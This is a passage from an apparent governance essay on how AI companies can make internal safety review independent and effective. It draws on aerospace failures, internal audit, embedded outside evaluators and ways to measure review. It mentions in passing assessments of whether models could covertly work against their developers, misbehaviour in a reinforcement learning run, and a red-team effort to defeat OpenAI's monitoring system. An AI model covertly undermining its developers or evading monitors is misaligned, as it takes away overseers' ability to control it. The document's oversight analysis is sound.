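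The ratio could easily be that high for a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, especially if a block only means two more weeks of testing. It is unlikely to be that high for a customer service chatbot. A company that already sorts projects by risk could therefore let any single reviewer veto projects with the most severe risks, and require two or three objections to block the others.

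All of this assumes that the reviewers make their mistakes independently. Suppose instead that they all read the same test report, and that in 20% of dangerous cases the report leaves the danger out. Everyone then misses it. If each reviewer also misses 12.5% of the other dangers, their individual miss rate is still 30% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125). But even when any one of them can block, the share of dangerous systems that pass rises to

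0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125^5 ≈ 0.20, or 20%.

This is about 80 times the original figure, and the voting rule now hardly matters. The company would gain more from letting one reviewer read the raw logs than from adding ten reviewers who read the same report.

A shared boss can have the same effect. If the boss makes it clear in one of every five dangerous cases that objections are unwelcome, all five reviewers may notice the danger in those cases and keep quiet. Better data wouldn't help, but a reviewer with a different boss might. OpenAI's September guidelines propose giving several senior managers individual vetoes over training runs. If those managers all answer to the same chief executive, their vetoes may provide much less protection than several independent checks would.

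The calculation also leaves out how a rule changes people's behaviour. A reviewer who knows that four colleagues can block a launch may read the file less carefully, while one who has to block it alone may hesitate for fear of being blamed.

### Whom reviewers report to

Two investigated failures in aerospace show how much a reviewer's independence depends on who employs them. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth, killing all seven people on board. Foam from the fuel tank had struck the left wing during launch and made a hole in it. Engineers who had seen the strike on film wanted pictures of the wing taken while the shuttle was in orbit, but the mission's managers never obtained any.

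The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found in its *Report* (2003) that engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, much as Thiokol's engineers had before the Challenger launch. NASA's safety staff also got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. The board called for an independent technical authority that would set the shuttle's technical requirements and be the only body allowed to waive them. The authority would also decide which events counted as anomalies and verify for itself that the shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedules or costs.

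Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in October 2018 and the other in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both accidents, a flight-control system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American regulator, had delegated much of the work of certifying the aircraft to Boeing employees, who acted on the agency's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries.

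The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report* on the 737 MAX (2020) cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey of these representatives, in which 39% of respondents reported potential undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Some of the representatives also knew that in a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the system activated unexpectedly, with results he considered catastrophic. The committee found no evidence that anyone had told the FAA.

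Boeing later reorganised the unit. In February 2024, an expert panel ordered by Congress found fewer opportunities for retaliation, but some remained, particularly through pay and the rankings used to decide layoffs. An AI company that changes who its head of safety reports to should therefore also check who sets that person's bonus.

Some of this transfers easily to AI companies. The person who grants exceptions to a safety rule should not also be responsible for the launch date, and the reviewers' funding should not come from the product they review. The imagined company could follow both principles without any new science.

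NASA's independent technical authority would be harder for AI companies to copy. NASA had a large body of written technical requirements, so an engineer could tell when someone needed a waiver. AI companies have far fewer such requirements, and phrases such as "sufficiently minimize" would give an authority little to enforce. A company would first have to write more specific rules, for example that nobody may use a new model internally until its misalignment monitor works.

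Boeing's representatives also acted for a regulator that could refuse to certify an aircraft. No American agency has to certify an AI model before its release, so reviewers at an AI company have no comparable regulator to turn to. Even if certification were required, it would be hard to keep up to date for products that change every few weeks.

### Who controls the budget and the data

Reviewers with a veto but no computing power can only judge the tests that others choose to run. A company can reduce this problem by having its directors set the safety budget a year ahead and requiring executives to give the directors a justification for any cut. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which rules on content on Facebook and Instagram, through a trust that it pays several years in advance, so it can't respond to an unwelcome decision by stopping next month's salaries.

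A contract can also oblige a company to follow an outside board's decisions. But if the company breaks the contract, a court will typically order it to pay compensation rather than follow the decision. Rights attached to shares are usually easier to enforce. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has this kind of power over who sits on the board of directors, though not over most launches.

Access to data affects reviewers' independence as much as money does. Reviewers should be able to open the raw results themselves, and the company should record every request it refuses. If reviewers have to ask the product team for each file, that team learns what worries them and can prepare an answer before they raise the concern.

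Sometimes the developer should not see the test data, so that it can't train its model to pass. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind staff describing an outside test in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". Such a test wouldn't reveal an incident that the company had kept to itself, so assessors also need access to internal records.

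### How dissent reaches the directors

If directors hear about a dispute only from the chief executive, they will hear the chief executive's side. The head of the review team could meet the directors' safety committee every quarter without other executives present. Because these meetings would be routine, speaking to directors privately wouldn't look like an accusation.

A reviewer who disagrees with a decision should also be able to attach a page in their own words that nobody else can edit. In the dispute over Google's Bard, this would have let senior leaders see the reviewers' recommendation as well as Jen Gennai's version of the assessment. For severe risks, the committee should receive the page before the launch. Directors work part-time, however, and will start to skim if they also receive every minor dispute, such as those about a chatbot's tone.

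At OpenAI, responsibility extends beyond the company's directors to its nonprofit. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, argues that the nonprofit kept total control only in the narrow area of safety and security after the company's restructuring, and must therefore answer for how it handled the Hugging Face attack. Formal control does little good unless someone with a concern can reach the people who hold it.

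Employees also need to know whom they may talk to. According to KJZZ, Mikita Balesni, one of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October, said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. OpenAI denies the researchers' allegations. The written rules the researchers asked for would make such a dispute easier to settle.

### How to record an override

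NASA provides a good example of an override on the record. In June 2006 its chief safety officer, Bryan O'Connor, and its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come off the tank. NASA's head, Michael Griffin, overruled them and explained his reasons in public, including that the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged. The two officials kept their objection on file but did not try to stop the flight, which returned safely that July.

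The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a launch with a one-in-fifty chance of disaster will usually go well. But outsiders know what the reviewers advised, who decided and why, which they don't know for most of the AI cases.

An override record should contain the recommendation in the reviewers' own words, the name of the executive who rejected it, their reasons and the evidence that would change their mind. The override should expire on a set date, like the sample conditional approval for the imagined launch. The executive should sign the record before the launch, because an account written afterwards may be influenced by the outcome. Lawyers may dislike a document that could help someone sue the company, but it would also help an executive whose careful decision turned out badly.

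### Three lines and internal audit

Many banks and other large companies divide these responsibilities according to the Institute of Internal Auditors' Three Lines Model. The first line is the people who build and run a product, and they are responsible for managing its risks. The second line is specialists in risk, safety and compliance, who advise the first line and challenge its decisions. The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board of directors.

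In the imagined company, the product managers would have to fix the vetting system, and the safety staff would decide how to test it. Internal auditors would later check whether the tests took place and whether anyone acted on the results. The auditors would not decide whether the model could launch, because they would then be checking their own decision.

*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) discusses all three lines, and *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) focuses on the third, internal audit. In the second paper, Schuett argued that frontier developers did not seem to follow best practice in managing risk, and that dangerous capabilities can appear unpredictably and go unnoticed. Internal auditors may not be able to find such a capability, but they can tell the directors whether the company's methods for finding it are adequate.

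An audit could start with a random sample of past launches. Suppose 10 of a company's 100 launches last year bypassed review. A sample of 10 would include at least one of them about 67% of the time, and a sample of 20 about 90%. The auditors must draw the sample from the system that puts models into service, because a launch that bypassed review won't be in the review team's files.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) considers how much an audit should cover beyond individual models, how much technical information the auditors need, who should employ them, and how often they should conduct audits. Auditors on the company's own staff can see secrets more easily than outside auditors, but they depend more on its executives. Frequent audits keep up with new models but take more time.

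Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that it works only if the auditors can recognise an ineffective practice. In *Changing Banking for Good* (2013), a British parliamentary commission said banks' three lines of defence had promoted "a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had blurred and that risk and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people making money. An AI company could reproduce these problems by appointing junior auditors who didn't understand its models.

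### Outside assessors inside the company

Some writers on banking treat outside auditors and regulators as a fourth line of defense. AI companies have started to add something similar. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

The companies then had to agree terms with the evaluators. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 22 September 2026) reported that OpenAI wanted time to fix any problems before assessors published them. This is common practice for security holes, since criminals could exploit them before they are fixed, but it can also delay bad news until it no longer affects a launch. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* says both companies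 had sought significant control over publication because they feared leaks of trade secrets.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly dispute without revealing what they contain. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) emphasises that Anthropic can't veto METR's conclusions. This is a real change, because Anthropic could stop METR from publishing its earlier reviews of the company's sabotage reports.

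Other evaluators have less freedom. Anthropic is developing three tiers of access, and only METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biological threat nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions.

In November, OpenAI signed its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. The table shows the main terms as of late November.

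| Assessor | Task | Main limits on access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture | No veto; METR can dispute redactions publicly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report | Narrow scope | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | Selected models and data; approved employees; four months | Two reports, with redactions of confidential information |
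| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, at first | Findings, after redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of alignment tests | Approved models, documents and researchers; six weeks | Nothing public about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Analysing models' inner workings during training | "Deep access", which OpenAI has not defined | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some public findings |

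Anthropic's agreement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised. OpenAI's agreements fall well short of employee-like access, though they cover important subjects. Within the training run it examines, METR can set its own priorities and run new searches. Transluce and OpenAI also intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027, which would cover how test results influence release decisions. If Transluce can publish what it learns, this would help outsiders understand whether review changes anything.

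thezvi points out that none of OpenAI's four assessors will check whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments. Internal auditors normally do that work, so OpenAI would still need a third line. The headings in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include dispute resolution, conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", so the company has at least addressed some of the usual problems.

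Critics can object that both companies choose their own assessors. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they assess. But Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm it already ran a joint business group with. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* (Tom's Guide), Anthropic will pay for Accenture's work, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

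METR depends less on such deals. In August it reported raising about $71 million in commitments over six months. But it still needs companies to give it access, and an assessor that publishes a harsh report may worry that the company won't invite it back. After its first sabotage review, METR also cautioned that its methods wouldn't work against a developer that tried to game them.

The companies' worries about secrecy have some basis. METR disclosed on 31 August that attackers had stolen a key it used for public AI models and had later probed its public systems, although it believed they had obtained nothing sensitive. Each outside organisation with deep access gives thieves another target. Assessors can reduce that risk by working on the company's own hardware, as METR does at Anthropic, but the company can then observe more of their work.

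Common standards would help an assessor resist weak terms for a review. AVERI, an organisation led by the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, has proposed a framework with four levels of assurance for AI audits. A shared scale could make clear that six weeks with selected documents supports a weaker conclusion than months with employee-like access. The framework's 47 co-authors include people from METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who know the practical problems but also have a stake in how the standard turns out.

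### Evasion, distance and ageing rules

Giving reviewers a veto can encourage people to avoid them. Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the approval of the joint safety board, which had the formal veto that many reviewers lack. But companies also bypass boards that can only advise. In 2022 Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-armed drones in schools without first consulting its AI ethics board, and nine of the board's 11 members resigned.

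A company can make review harder to bypass by setting up its software so that a model can't go into service without a valid approval from the reviewers. OpenAI already uses a central system to authorise research jobs. A team could still describe a new model as a minor update to avoid review, so auditors would have to check some of those descriptions. A reviewer's block could also lapse after ten working days unless the reviewer gives a reason and says what evidence would lift it. Teams would have less reason to evade a block if they knew how to get it lifted.

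Independent reviewers may also lose touch with the work, which can have serious consequences. In the review of the Boeing 737 MAX, key FAA staff were independent of Boeing but didn't know how powerful the MCAS flight-control software had become, while the Boeing employees who knew more depended on the company for their careers. Companies could have reviewers sit with the engineers every day while someone outside the product unit sets the reviewers' pay and assigns their work. They could also move reviewers between projects every year or two, before loyalty to one team outweighs the benefit of knowing it well.

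Fixed rules go out of date quickly in this industry. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* examined Anthropic's 2023 promise to define the ASL-4 safety level by the time it reached ASL-3. When Anthropic released a model under ASL-3 in May 2025, its policy included capability thresholds for ASL-4 but not the detailed warning tests the company had originally promised. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

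Anthropic had a reasonable case for replacing tests written before anyone had seen the models. But a company can update its tests while keeping stable the rules about who decides, what happens by default and how dissent reaches the directors, because those rules don't depend on the latest model. It could also refuse to apply a weaker rule to any system already under review. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard eight days before activating it. Under such a policy, it would have had to meet the old standard or openly record an exception.

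### Measuring whether review works

A company can count how many decisions review changed by comparing each submitted plan with the approved version. It should count only changes that reduce a stated risk, because product teams can ask for more than they want in order to have something to give up. A low count, like a low number of rejected projects, can mean either that the board is weak or that teams respect it.

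The number of overrides is also ambiguous. A company may have none because it respects its reviewers, or because they recommend only what they expect the chief executive to accept. An anonymous question to reviewers, such as whether they softened a recommendation in the past three months, would help distinguish these cases. If companies published the number of overrides and the number of decisions that reviewers changed, and an outside assessor checked the figures, the public could use them to estimate how often reviewers win, rather than relying on leaks.

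Overdue conditions are easier to interpret. If a company approved launches subject to 40 conditions with deadlines and teams missed nine of those deadlines, it launched products on promises it didn't keep on time. The company should measure lateness against the original deadline, or managers can lower the number of overdue conditions by granting extensions.

The company should measure the time to a decision from when someone first writes the concern down, which may be weeks before it reaches a formal meeting. It should report the slowest cases as well as the median. If it settles nine concerns in two days each and leaves the tenth unresolved for two months, the median is still two days, even though the tenth may be the most important.

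The most direct evidence of a failed review is a problem that it missed and someone found after release. The company should separate dangers that reviewers never considered from those they noticed and judged acceptable, because better tests help with the first kind and better judgement with the second. It should also report how closely it monitored for problems, since a company that cuts its monitoring will find fewer of them.

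Two separate teams can help estimate how many problems nobody has found. Suppose a company's reviewers find 20 faults in a system, outside assessors find 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The outsiders' list suggests that the reviewers catch two-thirds of the faults (10 of 15), so the estimated total is

20 × 15 / 10 = 30.

Together the teams found 25 different faults, which leaves about five that both missed. Biologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally easy to find. If both teams rely on the same test report, their lists will overlap too much and the estimate will be too low.

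A company can also measure its reviewers' miss rate by hiding known faults in the files it gives them. METR and Redwood Research ran a comparable test on OpenAI's monitoring system when they spent three weeks trying to defeat it. If reviewers miss six of 20 planted faults, the estimated miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from about 12% to 54%. Planted faults can only resemble dangers somebody has already imagined, so reviewers may do worse on unforeseen dangers.
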